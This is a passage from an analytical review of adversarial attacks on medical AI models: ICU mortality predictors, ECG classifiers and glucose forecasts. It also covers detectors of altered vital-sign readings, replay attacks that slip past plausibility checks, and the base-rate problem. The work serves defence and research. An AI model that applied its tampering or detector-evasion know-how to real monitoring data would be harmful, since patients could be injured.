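Tests on intensive care models go back further. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) looked for the entries in a patient's record that matter most to a prediction, so that staff could take extra care in measuring them. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital, using 37,559 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Each record held up to 48 hours of six vital signs and 13 laboratory values.

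The network had a good AUROC, 0.909, but its precision was 41 percent, so about six in ten of its predictions of death were wrong even on unaltered readings.

Sun and colleagues had full access to the network. For each patient whose outcome it had predicted correctly, they looked for a small set of changes that would reverse the prediction. For more than half of the patients predicted to survive, altering about 3 percent of the entries, or about 27 of the 912 in a full record, changed the prediction to death. No single change exceeded 15 percent of that measurement's range in the data, and the average change was below 2 percent.

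A change of 15 percent of the range can be clinically large. If the recorded heart rates ran from 40 to 160, it would be 18 beats a minute, much more than the four-beat drift that can change a NEWS2 score. But the average change was far smaller, and a model is fragile if 27 mostly tiny changes switch its prediction from survival to death.

The result is less worrying for bedside monitors because it was easier to change the network's prediction from survival to death than from death to survival. Changes in the easier direction add to the model's many false alarms, which are usually less dangerous than a missed deterioration. However, Sun and colleagues also made the network predict survival for some dying patients.

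The network was most susceptible to changes in laboratory values. For changing its prediction from survival to death, the six highest-ranked inputs were sodium, carbon dioxide, bicarbonate, glucose, creatinine and albumin. The first vital sign, heart rate, came seventh. For changing it from death to survival, the top six were again laboratory values, led by creatinine, and diastolic blood pressure came seventh. Laboratory values come from blood samples, not from a monitor's continuous stream, so someone who could alter only that stream would have had less effective inputs to work with.

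That ranking holds only for this network, which is now eight years old. Newer tests have taken other approaches. *SurvAttack* (2024) is a black-box test on survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death. It uses a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of clinical concepts, to alter health records. Its results apply to someone who can edit the record, and have little bearing on changes made to a heart rate before it reaches the record.

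In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to altered sensor streams. They simulated altering one reading in each of three settings: glucose for the twelve patients with diabetes, pacemaker rate for a model predicting death in intensive care, and heart rate for a model predicting sepsis. The simulated attacker could also read the patient's other measurements to keep the false value consistent with them.

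The mortality model had an AUROC of 0.87. The sepsis model scored 0.278 on a scale where 1 is best and a model that never predicts sepsis scores 0, so it was often wrong or late even without interference.

*ROAST* is mainly about training detectors that catch altered data, and its plot of misled forecasts covers the glucose patients. For the intensive care models, the team scored each patient's vulnerability by multiplying the change in the reading by a fixed weight. That score does not measure how much the prediction changed, so it can't settle step three. The false pacemaker rates were also higher than any in the dataset. Elnawawy and colleagues consider them clinically plausible, but a simple check against past records would have flagged every one.

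Researchers have also begun to test language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, on intensive care data. *DeVisE* (2025) tests these models' predictions of death in hospital and length of stay, based on data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. It replaces the value of a vital sign with one from a different severity band. The bands range from very low to very high and are based on clinical guidelines.

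A sound model should change its prediction when a normal blood pressure becomes a very low one, so this test checks whether a model responds correctly, like the work by Pias and colleagues on models that miss deterioration. It leaves out patients who died or left intensive care within the first day, whom a false vital sign could harm soonest. Published studies do not yet seem to include a search for the smallest change to the vital signs that would mislead a language model.

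The same is true of the dosing models that Ren and Liao tested with random noise and with fixed lactate levels.

### ECG traces that clinicians read correctly

The clearest case of fragility is an ECG model. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) used 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute and taken from a single pair of electrodes, as in a smartwatch. The team trained a neural network, using a design that had done very well in the competition, to classify each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), some other rhythm, or noise. It classified 88 percent of the test recordings correctly.

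Han and colleagues altered test ECG recordings using full knowledge of the network that classified them. Earlier methods, developed for photographs, left small square steps in the trace that no heart produces, so the team smoothed the changes to make the result look like an ordinary ECG. The network gave a different answer for 74 percent of the recordings it had originally classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the team aimed for the answer "normal", a mistake that would leave a patient untreated.

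Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical activity, then compared the traces in two ways:

- They looked at 250 pairs, each made up of an original and its altered version, and judged whether both showed the same type of rhythm. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6 percent.
- They tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs. They succeeded 62 percent of the time with the smoothed traces and 95 percent of the time with traces altered by the older method.

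The first comparison shows that the network is fragile, because its answer changed even though people qualified to judge said the correct answer had not. In the glucose simulation, by contrast, a high input led to a high forecast.

In the second comparison, the two specialists scored 65 and 59 percent, an average of 62, while guessing would give 50. Han and colleagues call the traces indistinguishable, which is a slight exaggeration. But the specialists knew that one trace in each pair was altered and could compare it with the original. A doctor reading a single ECG in a clinic has neither advantage and would probably notice less.

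Han and colleagues also made 1,000 slightly different versions of one altered trace by adding random noise, and the network misread all of them. Across the test set, adding noise left traces that still misled the network for 87.6 percent of the recordings for which the original search had worked. A little noise in transmission would therefore not reliably restore the right answer.

They attribute the difference between people and the network to the features each relies on. Cardiologists read coarse features, such as the time between beats and the shape of the small wave before each beat, and a small change in voltage barely affects these. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, add that training rewards a network only for right answers, so it does not favor the features people use over faint statistical patterns that happen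 to go with a diagnosis. Those patterns can work well on ordinary recordings, which is why the network's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### Training ECG models to resist

The most widely used remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer shows the model altered examples along with their correct answers. In symbols, the developer looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

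where $y$ is the correct answer for the recording $x$, $L$ is a penalty for wrong answers, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each recording, and the outer part adjusts the model to do well in spite of it. This is expensive because the computer has to repeat the inner search throughout training.

It can also make the model worse at its normal task. Wiedeman and Wang trained ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs are averaged, on two public ECG collections. The table gives the percentage of recordings that the ensembles classified correctly. The alterations were smoothed, like those of Han and colleagues, and the attacker knew every network in the ensemble.

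| ECG collection | Training | Unaltered | Mild alteration | Stronger alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lead, four classes | Ordinary | 83.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| Single-lead, four classes | Adversarial | 83.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| 12-lead, nine classes | Ordinary | 80.3 | 29.1 | 7.5 |
| 12-lead, nine classes | Adversarial | 58.4 | 40.4 | 21.8 |

On the single-lead recordings, adversarial training cost almost nothing and helped a great deal. On the 12-lead recordings, the kind a hospital normally takes, it cost 22 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered ECGs and gained 11 on mildly altered ones. If right and wrong answers count equally, the training is worthwhile only when the share $q$ of altered ECGs satisfies

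$$q > \frac{21.9}{21.9+11.3} \approx 0.66$$

About two-thirds of all ECGs would have to be altered, and nothing suggests that the true share is anywhere near that. For the single-lead recordings, the same calculation gives about 4 percent. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the difference to the size of the recordings, since a 12-lead recording contains many more numbers. They argue that a network of limited size has to give up some useful patterns to ignore the fragile ones.

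Averaging several networks helps a little by itself. Han and colleagues misled a single network on 74 percent of its correct answers. Under similar conditions, the ordinary single-lead ensemble lost only about 18 percent of its own. This protection disappeared against stronger alterations, because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same patterns and share the same weaknesses.

Wiedeman and Wang therefore pushed the networks in an ensemble to rely on different patterns, partly by giving each a different band of frequencies. This added about 10 minutes to roughly six hours of training per network. On 12-lead ECGs, accuracy stayed at 80.3 percent for unaltered recordings but was 24.4 percent for mildly altered ones, slightly lower than the ordinary ensemble's.

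The ensemble did become better at flagging its mistakes, because its networks now disagreed more often when their joint answer was wrong. Averaged over all possible cut-offs for what counts as doubtful, it flagged 61 percent of its mistakes on mildly altered recordings, compared with 27 percent for the ordinary ensemble. Hospital software could pass doubtful recordings to a clinician.

To estimate the benefit, Wiedeman and Wang ran a simulation in which half the recordings were altered and clinicians, assumed to be always right, read the doubtful ones. On the 12-lead recordings, their ensemble and clinicians together made the fewest mistakes of any combination they tested. Assuming that clinicians are always right is generous for ECGs in general but more reasonable for altered ones, since the specialists in the earlier study nearly always saw the same rhythm in the original and altered versions.

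Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared six approaches on PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1.

| Approach | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Smoothing the trace first | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, which removes noise from the trace first | 0.801 | 0.384 |
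| Averaging the answers for many noisy copies | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same kind of alteration | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Jia and Liao's method, CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |

Cleaning the trace first did not help, and removing noise with CardioDefense gave a considerably worse result than using no defence. Jia and Liao argue that a general noise filter keeps smoothed alterations because they look like part of the heartbeat.

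Adversarial training did best on altered traces and lost almost nothing on unaltered ones, which seems to contradict Wiedeman and Wang's 12-lead result. The two teams used different networks and diagnoses, and probably different strengths of alteration. PTB-XL is also a much larger collection, which may have given the model enough examples to learn to classify both altered and unaltered traces. Jia and Liao's adversarially trained model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of alteration used to test it. As Han and colleagues point out, such training protects against known methods of alteration but not necessarily against later ones.

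Jia and Liao object to adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation, and to averaging over noisy copies because running the network many times for each recording delays the result. That delay could be a real problem for software that has to react to each heartbeat, but it is probably acceptable in a program that already waits for half a minute of ECG before answering.

Jia and Liao's own method, CPR, needs only one run. It separates the waves of the heartbeat from the background and bases the diagnosis on the waves. It scores the same as the noisy-copies approach in the table, but that approach has a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a certain size. The proof for CPR covers only changes that lie entirely outside the heartbeat waves, and it treats part of the network as a linear function. CPR also appears sensitive to changes in its training. When Jia and Liao removed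 one of its training rules, its score on altered traces fell to 0.273, about half that of the undefended model.

They also tested the models on a different ECG collection without retraining them. On that collection's unaltered recordings, the ordinary model scored 0.546, hardly better than the 0.532 it scored on deliberately altered recordings from the collection it was trained on. The errors came partly from differences in equipment, patients and labels, which any hospital buying such a model has to expect. For most patients, this loss of accuracy is presumably a much bigger danger than someone altering their ECG.

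Training on altered examples may also have benefits unrelated to security, which might justify the extra computing. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) used it to cope with a shortage of data. Their model is designed to detect weak pumping of the heart from children's ECGs, and small hospitals rarely have enough recordings to train such a model. The full training set contained 124,265 ECGs from one large children's hospital. By training on altered versions of the recordings that were hardest for the model to classify, the team achieved competitive results with a tenth of that set, especially for some groups such as children with pacemakers.

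According to *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, few studies of cardiovascular models test them on deliberately altered inputs or offer guarantees about robustness.

### What the attackers in these tests had

The attackers in most of these experiments had advantages that someone altering a live stream may lack. The ECG searches worked on a complete recording, so the change to the first second could depend on data from the last. In a live stream, the first second is sent to the receiver before the last is recorded.

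The intensive care search had the same advantage on a larger scale, because Sun and colleagues could alter any of the measurements from a 48-hour period at once. In a hospital, most of those values would already have reached the record and the screens, and staff might have acted on them. The experiment therefore resembles tampering with a stored file more than altering readings in transit. Wiedeman and Wang raise medical fraud as a motive for altering ECGs, for example to support a profitable diagnosis. Altering a stored recording suits that purpose much better than it suits an attempt to injure a patient.

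The other large assumption is that the attacker knows the model. Han, Sun, and Wiedeman and Wang all gave their attacker access to the network itself. The glucose simulation counts as black-box, but its search ranked candidate readings by the model's error, so the attacker needed the model's outputs, though not its inner workings. A company that sells a dosing app or an ECG reader publishes neither. This secrecy makes the attack harder, but it is a poor substitute for an authentication tag, which works even if everyone knows how the model was built.

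The altered values also have to reach the model more or less as the attacker chose them. Han and colleagues found that added noise often made no difference, but they did not test what a hospital's software does to the data on the way. A gateway that passes on only one in every 60 heart rate readings would discard most of the attacker's pattern, and a different sampling rate from the experiment's might distort it.

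These obstacles matter little for the crude alteration in the glucose study, which works even if the person sending the false value knows nothing about the model. Small, chosen changes need much more knowledge, and the strongest evidence that they work comes from tests on ECG models.

All of the networks were also research models. Some share a general design with marketed products, and the glucose network is similar in type to the one in d-Nav, the insulin-dosing app. But a manufacturer's software may smooth its inputs, reject some of them or combine the network with fixed rules, and any of these could make it easier or harder to mislead. Only the manufacturer, or testers it gives access to, can run the same kind of search on the product itself to find out.

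## Detecting altered readings from the data alone

If a device sends its readings without an authentication tag, or a number was already false when the tag was added, the receiving software can only look for the change in the readings themselves. Step four of the argument is that no automatic check catches the change, and researchers have built many detectors that aim to catch it. Most test whether the readings could have come from the patient.

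A detector's recall is the share of the altered data that it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Papers tend to report recall first. Precision may matter more on a ward, because attacks are rare and there are many patients, so false alarms can outnumber real ones.

### Three levels of plausibility

A reading is physiologically plausible if a living patient could produce it. Software can test this for one value, a series of values, or several signals together.

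A range check on a single value needs only an upper and a lower bound. *DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) takes its bounds from clinical reference standards and device specifications, allowing a heart rate from 20 to 300 beats a minute, an oxygen saturation from 50 to 100 percent, and a temperature from 32 to 42.5°C. Bounds this wide catch little besides gross errors.

A reading can be plausible on its own but implausible given the one before it. A glucose value of 162 is unremarkable, for example, unless the value five minutes earlier was 62. Hasan and colleagues allow heart rate to change by at most five beats per minute from one reading to the next, and oxygen saturation by at most one point. Such limits make sense only for a given interval between readings. They describe theirs as suited to 25 readings a second, yet they apply the same heart rate limit to irregular intensive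 care records, where a patient's heart rate can easily change by more than that between entries.

The third level is agreement between signals that share a cause. Each heartbeat produces an electrical signal in the ECG and, a moment later, a pulse of blood in the finger, so the heart rate from the ECG should match the pulse rate from the oximeter. Salem, Alsubhi and colleagues (2021) plotted both rates for two intensive care patients in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Mitigation in Internet of Medical Things*, and the curves rise and fall together. In the same records, breathing speeds up as oxygen falls.

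### When the truth looks less plausible

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 78 and then the heart stops. The monitor correctly sends 0, and someone changes the 0 to 75 on its way to the health record.

| Test | True reading, 0 | False reading, 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 20 and 300 | Fails | Passes |
| Within 5 beats of the last reading, 78 | Fails | Passes |
| Agrees with the oximeter, which finds no pulse | Passes | Fails |

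Software that used only the first two tests would flag the true reading and accept the false one. The third test gets this case right, unless someone has also altered the oximeter's signal.

Checking whether two signals agree can also mislead. In pulseless electrical activity, a form of cardiac arrest, the ECG shows an organised rhythm while the heart pumps almost no blood, so the ECG and the pulse oximeter disagree even though no one has altered the data. Much more often, they disagree because the oximeter's finger clip has slipped.

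This confusion shows up in tests on real recordings. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, used 627 intensive care recordings of about five minutes, each with an ECG, an oximeter signal and an alarm for a life-threatening rhythm that experts had judged true or false. They altered copies of ten-second windows, so they knew what each altered window had replaced. Then they trained a classifier to sort windows into real crises, sensor faults and attacks.

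The classifier recognised attacks very well, with an F1 score of 0.97. But it correctly identified only 2 of the 92 test windows from real crises, labelling 71 as attacks and 19 as faults. This is partly because it was trained on only about 530 crisis windows, against many thousands of altered ones. Cutting the crisis recordings into more overlapping windows for training raised the F1 score for crises from 0 to about 0.22, which is still poor. If a hospital let such software discard suspicious readings, it would lose data mainly from the patients in most danger.

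### How a detector decides

Most detectors work in the same three steps:

1. Cut the stream into short windows, such as ten seconds of ECG or 15 successive heart rates.
2. Give each window a score for how unusual it is.
3. Raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The methods differ mainly in how they score new data. A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the new data lies from the most similar data in its training set. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal examples and flags anything outside it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a window of readings and rebuilds it. It is trained only on normal windows, so a badly rebuilt window is suspect. All three can be trained without examples of attacks. Supervised detectors train on labelled examples of both normal and altered data, which tends to make them better at detecting the kinds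 of alteration they were trained on.

Lowering the detection threshold catches more altered windows but also flags more genuine ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Two early approaches

In *HealthGuard*, Newaz, Sikder and colleagues (2019) built one of the earlier detectors that check whether readings from different devices agree. Exercise raises heart rate, breathing and sweating together, so a heart rate that climbs alone is suspicious. They combined vital signs from eight types of device and trained four standard methods on simulated attacks and on twelve situations without an attack, from sleep to stroke. The best methods reached 91 percent accuracy and an F1 score of about 90 percent. With only four devices, accuracy fell to between 77 and 84 percent, depending on the method. This fits the idea that each extra signal makes a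 false one harder to hide.

However, the data undermine the idea, because Newaz and colleagues assembled them from nine separate sources, and the glucose and heart rate in one record did not come from the same person. Any relationships the software learned between signals were therefore partly a product of combining the sources. Accuracy also overstates how well the software detects attacks. Of the 20,000 examples, 17,000 contained no attack, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 85 percent of the time. The attacks also included keeping a device from sleeping and disabling a device, and the paper gives no separate recall for false readings.

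Another approach adds evidence from the network. WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a public dataset from a patient-monitoring testbed, pairs a few vital signs with the network traffic that carried them, and includes man-in-the-middle and injection attacks. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins audited it by training the same type of classifier on different parts of the data. The classifier trained on all the data caught every attack with no false alarms. When they removed the connection flags and the details that identify computers, such as network addresses, it caught only 49 percent of the attacks. The sending computer's address alone had supplied 59 percent of the information the original classifier relied on.

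The classifier had mostly learned which machine the attacks came from in one laboratory session, and in a hospital it would encounter different machines. It caught 65 percent of attacks using vital signs alone and 46 percent using network data alone, but its overall score was lower with vital signs because it made more mistakes on normal data. Near-perfect results on this dataset are therefore suspect until someone checks which columns the detector used.

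### Choosing which patients to learn from

A detector trained on many patients' readings can become too tolerant. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector for glucose might flag any reading more than 20 mg/dL from every reading in its training set. Anna's past readings are 95, 104, 110, 118 and 126 mg/dL. Ben, whose diabetes is harder to control, has readings of 105, 140, 188, 205 and 230. If someone sends a false reading of 200 for Anna, a detector trained on both patients accepts it because it is close to Ben's 188 and 205. A detector trained only on Anna's readings would flag it, since it is 74 mg/dL above her highest.

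| Training data | Nearest past reading to 200 | Distance | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna only | 126 | 74 | Yes |
| Ben only | 205 | 5 | No |
| Both | 205 | 5 | No |

The false 200 is hard to detect in Ben's data because he has genuine high readings. If the detector trains on both patients, the false 200 is also hard to detect in Anna's data, where it should stand out. Training on Anna's data alone solves this problem, but Ben's genuine 230 is then 104 away from the nearest training reading, so the detector raises false alarms for him.

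In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested this idea on the twelve patients with diabetes from the forecasting experiments. They trained three detectors only on the three patients whose forecasts had been hardest to mislead. Compared with training on all twelve, recall rose by 27.5 percent for the nearest-neighbour detector and 16.8 percent for the one-class support vector machine. Training on three patients picked at random gave smaller gains, so using less data does not fully explain the benefit. Precision fell by 5 percent for the nearest-neighbour detector, much as Ben's case would suggest, but rose by 7.5 percent for the support vector machine.

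The third detector, MAD-GAN, found every altered reading regardless of which patients it was trained on. It analyzes sequences of readings, and a false high value generally appears as a sudden jump, which may explain this result. This suggests that the choice of training patients matters less than examining how readings change over time, at least for alterations this large.

*ROAST* (2026) extends the method to intensive care data. Elnawawy and colleagues also added altered examples from the chosen patients to the training data, as many as there were normal ones, so that the detector would not learn too narrow a definition of normal. Recall rose by an average of 16.2 percent in the black-box setting and 3.93 percent in the white-box setting.

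These gains are relative, so a rise in recall from 0.50 to 0.58 counts as 16 percent, although it is only 8 percentage points. In a wider comparison across five detectors and four kinds of attack, average recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so the detectors still missed nearly three in ten of their altered samples. The benefit usually held when the attack differed from the one used to choose the patients, but for one of the four attacks recall fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62.

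The 16.2 percent also depends heavily on a single result. It averages nine combinations of detector and dataset, and one of them, the support vector machine on the intensive care mortality data, improved by 89.8 percent. If the figure is a plain average, the other eight improved by about 7 percent on average. The support vector machine's gain came on the out-of-range pacemaker rates, which could be caught without a trained detector.

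Precision mostly held steady, but the nearest-neighbour detector's precision dropped from 0.60 to 0.39 in the white-box setting. The support vector machine kept its precision, but at only 0.54. A program that flagged everything would score 0.50 if half the test data were altered, as in the training data.

### Comparing signals and moments at once

DSTAN-Med (Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a supervised detector meant to use the second and third levels of plausibility together. It processes the last 15 readings of six signals along two paths. One path compares the signals with each other, so it can pick up an oxygen value that does not fit the breathing rate. The other compares each moment with the other moments, which helps it detect slow drifts. Both use attention, a technique in which a network learns how much weight to give each item when processing another. The network merges the two paths,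 looks for short local patterns, repeats the process through seven layers and predicts whether the window contains an altered reading.

Hasan and colleagues compared it with four earlier methods. The best of these was TranAD, which also uses attention. The table shows results for the smallest alterations they tried.

| Data | TranAD recall | DSTAN-Med recall | DSTAN-Med precision |
|---|---|---|---|
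| Intensive care vital signs | 65.6% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| Intensive care waveforms | 64.2% | 72.5% | 86.8% |
| Wearables on 15 healthy volunteers | 60.8% | 68.2% | 84.4% |

The gain is fairly consistent across quite different equipment, at 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points. The comparison between signals and the comparison over time both seem to contribute. In a test with a mix of alterations, recall fell from 88.6 percent for the whole system to 79.4 percent without the first and 76.7 percent without the second.

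The last stage is a plausibility filter that cancels the network's alarm when all six current readings are within bounds and have changed by no more than the permitted step. It never raises an alarm itself, even for an impossible value. The filter raised precision by 3.6 to 4.2 points. The paper also reports a 0.2-point gain in recall, which a rule that only cancels alarms cannot produce, so the versions with and without the filter probably came from separate training runs.

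The filter could cancel a correct alarm about the false heart rate of 75. Hasan and colleagues argue that this will rarely happen, because an attacker does not know the patient's condition well enough to deceive staff and stay within every limit. That seems optimistic, because their threat model includes an attacker who intercepts the messages and so would know the patient's readings.

### Replayed readings

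A replay is the hardest case for any plausibility test because the readings are real. If someone resends an hour of a patient's normal heart rates, every value is within bounds, the changes over time are believable, and the rhythm is the patient's own.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested six general-purpose detectors, including TranAD, on alterations to the oximeter signal. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 10 percent of normal windows, then counted how many altered windows it flagged.

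| Alteration | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Sustained values outside the plausible range | 89–98% |
| Sustained values inside the plausible range | 38–68% |
| Replay of genuine earlier readings | 10–20% |

A program that flagged windows at random would catch about 10 percent of any type of alteration, so the replay results are close to random. In the five-step argument, $p_4$ is the chance that no automatic check catches the alteration. For these replays it is at least 0.8, even with a false-alarm rate that no ward would accept.

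They also built a detector to check whether the two signals agree. It compares the two heart rates and checks that a pulse follows each beat within 80 to 600 milliseconds. It did little better on replays, because the timing of real pulses varies too much for a short mismatch to stand out in a ten-second window. When both signals came from the same earlier stretch, they still agreed, and every detector did about as well as chance.

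The detectors also did badly on very short spikes, but these rarely changed whether a simple heart-rate alarm would sound, because the alarm rules require several beats in a row. Replays often changed whether the alarm would sound. A recall figure that counts a missed spike and a missed replay equally does not reflect this difference.

Plausibility checks can even add a weakness. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins simulated a monitor that sounds an alarm only when the ECG and the oximeter agree, a common way to cut false alarms. This reduced alarms on normal windows from 15 percent to 3.7 percent, but the monitor also missed more real emergencies. Replaying the oximeter signal alone silenced 38 percent of the alarms that should have sounded, but had no effect on a monitor using only the ECG. The 38 percent figure is rough because it comes from only 47 windows, but the mechanism is clear, since a fault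 or forgery in either signal can stop an alarm that requires both to agree.

Salem and colleagues consider an attacker who watches for an emergency and then replays old, normal data so that no alarm sounds. Their scheme guards against this with an authentication tag and a sequence number, so the receiver doesn't have to judge whether the readings look right. Both devices derive the key from the distance between them, which they estimate from the strength of the radio signal. This is unusual, because designers normally prefer random keys.

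The high detection accuracy and 3 percent false-alarm rate in their abstract are for medical emergencies, not attacks. After checking the tag, their software compares the patient's signals with recent ones and raises an alarm if several change together. It caught every emergency in a test on two patients' records, but the test did not measure how many altered readings it would find.

### The attacks in the tests are all simulated

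Hasan and colleagues say that no public set of patient-monitoring data contains labelled real attacks. Real attacks are crimes that organisations must report to the authorities, and staging one on equipment in clinical use could hurt someone. The WUSTL testbed comes closest, with attacks staged in a laboratory. Other researchers alter copies of genuine recordings.

Adding alterations artificially is reasonable, and it lets the researcher know the right answer for every window. But the detector is then trained, or at least tested, only on alterations its designers thought of. Hasan and colleagues used four shapes (a spike, a frozen value, a slow drift and a constant offset) and altered one signal at a time. They describe some of these as stand-ins for replay, but none of them resends a genuine earlier stretch of data. Their strong results are therefore compatible with the weak replay results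 of Ugwuabonyi and Perkins.

The simulated attackers are also unaware of the detector. Elnawawy and colleagues state this limit for *ROAST* and expect that an attacker who took the detector into account could lower its recall. Hasan and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who cannot see inside their detector, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins fixed all their alterations in advance. The published recall figures are therefore closer to an upper estimate of recall against a well-informed attacker, but they may be about right for a clumsy one who sends values outside the plausible range.

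### Ten altered windows in a million

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if altered readings were rare. Suppose a hospital's detector examines 1,000,000 windows, of which 10 are altered. If it has a recall of 90 percent and flags only 1 percent of normal windows, which is better than anything in the tests above, it would catch about 9 altered windows and wrongly flag about 10,000 normal ones.

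It catches 9 of the 10 altered windows. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. Staff would receive about 10,009 alarms, and 9 would be right, or roughly one in 1,100. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of windows that are altered, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ decides almost everything. Perfect recall would add one correct alarm to the 9, while cutting false alarms helps a great deal:

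| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The fallacy is to assume that an alarm from a detector with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate is probably right, without considering how rare attacks are.

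With a new window every five seconds, as in the tests by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, one bed produces 17,280 windows a day, so 58 beds produce about a million. The 10,000 false alarms would come to about 173 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes, on top of the alarms that already tire staff.

The share of 10 in a million is invented, and nobody has published a real one. The real share could well be far lower, since most hospitals may never experience such an attack, and the precision would then be even lower.

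The arithmetic also affects how to interpret the precision figures in papers. Hasan and colleagues started an alteration at about one time step in 20 and counted a 15-step window as altered if it contained any altered reading. If their test windows followed that rule, more than half were altered. A precision of 87.6 percent then implies that the detector also flagged at least 12 percent of the unaltered windows, which in the hospital example would mean about 120,000 false alarms.

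An attack that lasts a minute fills a dozen successive windows, so the software could wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. This would reduce false alarms, though probably much less than if errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring two suspicious windows in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and requiring three would cut it to one in a million. In practice, a loose electrode or an unusual heart rhythm disturbs every window for as long as it lasts, and overlapping windows share half their data.

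### Compared with checks that use keys

An authentication tag avoids the base-rate problem because it does not depend on the patient. A crisis, a slipped finger clip or an unusual but harmless rhythm cannot make a correct tag fail. If someone without the key altered the ten windows in transit, a receiver that checks tags and sequence numbers would reject all ten, including replays, which data-based detectors can hardly find. The receiver's false alarms have technical causes that a technician can fix, such as an expired certificate, whereas a data-based detector's false alarms come from differences between patients and recur as new patients are admitted.

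Ugwuabonyi and Perkins similarly think that detecting coordinated alterations, in which the signals still agree with each other, probably requires evidence from outside the waveform, such as cryptographic authentication, the origin of the data or network traffic.

Data-based checks are more useful for sensor faults, which are common and which keys cannot detect. About 11 percent of the windows in the recordings that Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used contained clear signs of disturbance, although these recordings centre on alarms and are probably worse than average. At that frequency, about nine in ten alerts from the hypothetical detector with 90 percent recall and 1 percent false alarms would be correct. Existing detectors perform much worse. The best of the six caught 29 percent of the disturbed windows and flagged 5 percent of the normal ones.

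The burden of a false alarm also depends on what people must do in response. For a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means about three doubtful readings a day. If an insulin app responded to each one by requesting a finger-prick test before a large dose, the test would confirm or correct the reading, whether the problem was a bad sensor, a replay or an altered message.

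## From a wrong prediction to harm to a patient

The last step of the argument is that no person catches the altered reading before the patient comes to harm. A wrong prediction can injure a patient only if a person or a device such as an insulin pump acts on it. Suppose a patient's true NEWS2 score is 5 and an altered heart rate lowers it to 3. The nurse then makes a wrong decision by planning the next check for four to six hours later instead of calling the medical team. The patient is injured only if their condition worsens in those hours and earlier treatment would have helped.

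Step five therefore contains two chances:

$$p_5 = d \times h$$

Here $d$ is the chance that someone acts on the wrong output, and $h$ is the chance that the action injures the patient before anyone corrects it. Researchers can estimate $d$ by watching clinicians in simulations. Nobody can measure $h$ by experiment, so the evidence comes from devices that failed by accident.

### Who can still catch the error

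The chance of catching a false reading depends largely on what there is to compare it with.

| Who or what acts | Possible checks | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse on a ward | The patient, a manual measurement, a colleague | Several patients at once and many false alarms |
| A doctor reading an ECG elsewhere | The trace itself, an older ECG, a call to the ward | The patient is out of sight, and the trace may be false too |
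| A person at home | How they feel, a finger-prick test | No colleague, little training, and they may be asleep |
| An insulin pump | Limits in its own software | It acts without asking anyone |

$d$ is close to 1 for the pump whenever its software accepts the false value. For the people, it depends on whether they make the comparison, and in experiments they often don't.

### Twenty nurses and six false blood pressures

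*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) tested this step directly with falsified monitors. Twenty German intensive care nurses, one at a time, took charge of a simulated ward at night, believing that the study was about improving workflows. Actors played three patients, and three more existed only on the central station in the hallway. A professional nurse who knew the plan acted as the colleague on duty.

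Each nurse started with a routine task, refilling a patient's blood thinner. Then an alarm sounded, and the first patient's bedside monitor and the central station both showed a critically low blood pressure. About a minute and a half later the same happened to the second patient, and then to the third, until all six monitors were sounding the alarm. The patients looked well, and those who could speak said they felt fine. A nurse who used the blood pressure cuff and stethoscope by the first bed heard a normal value over a loudspeaker.

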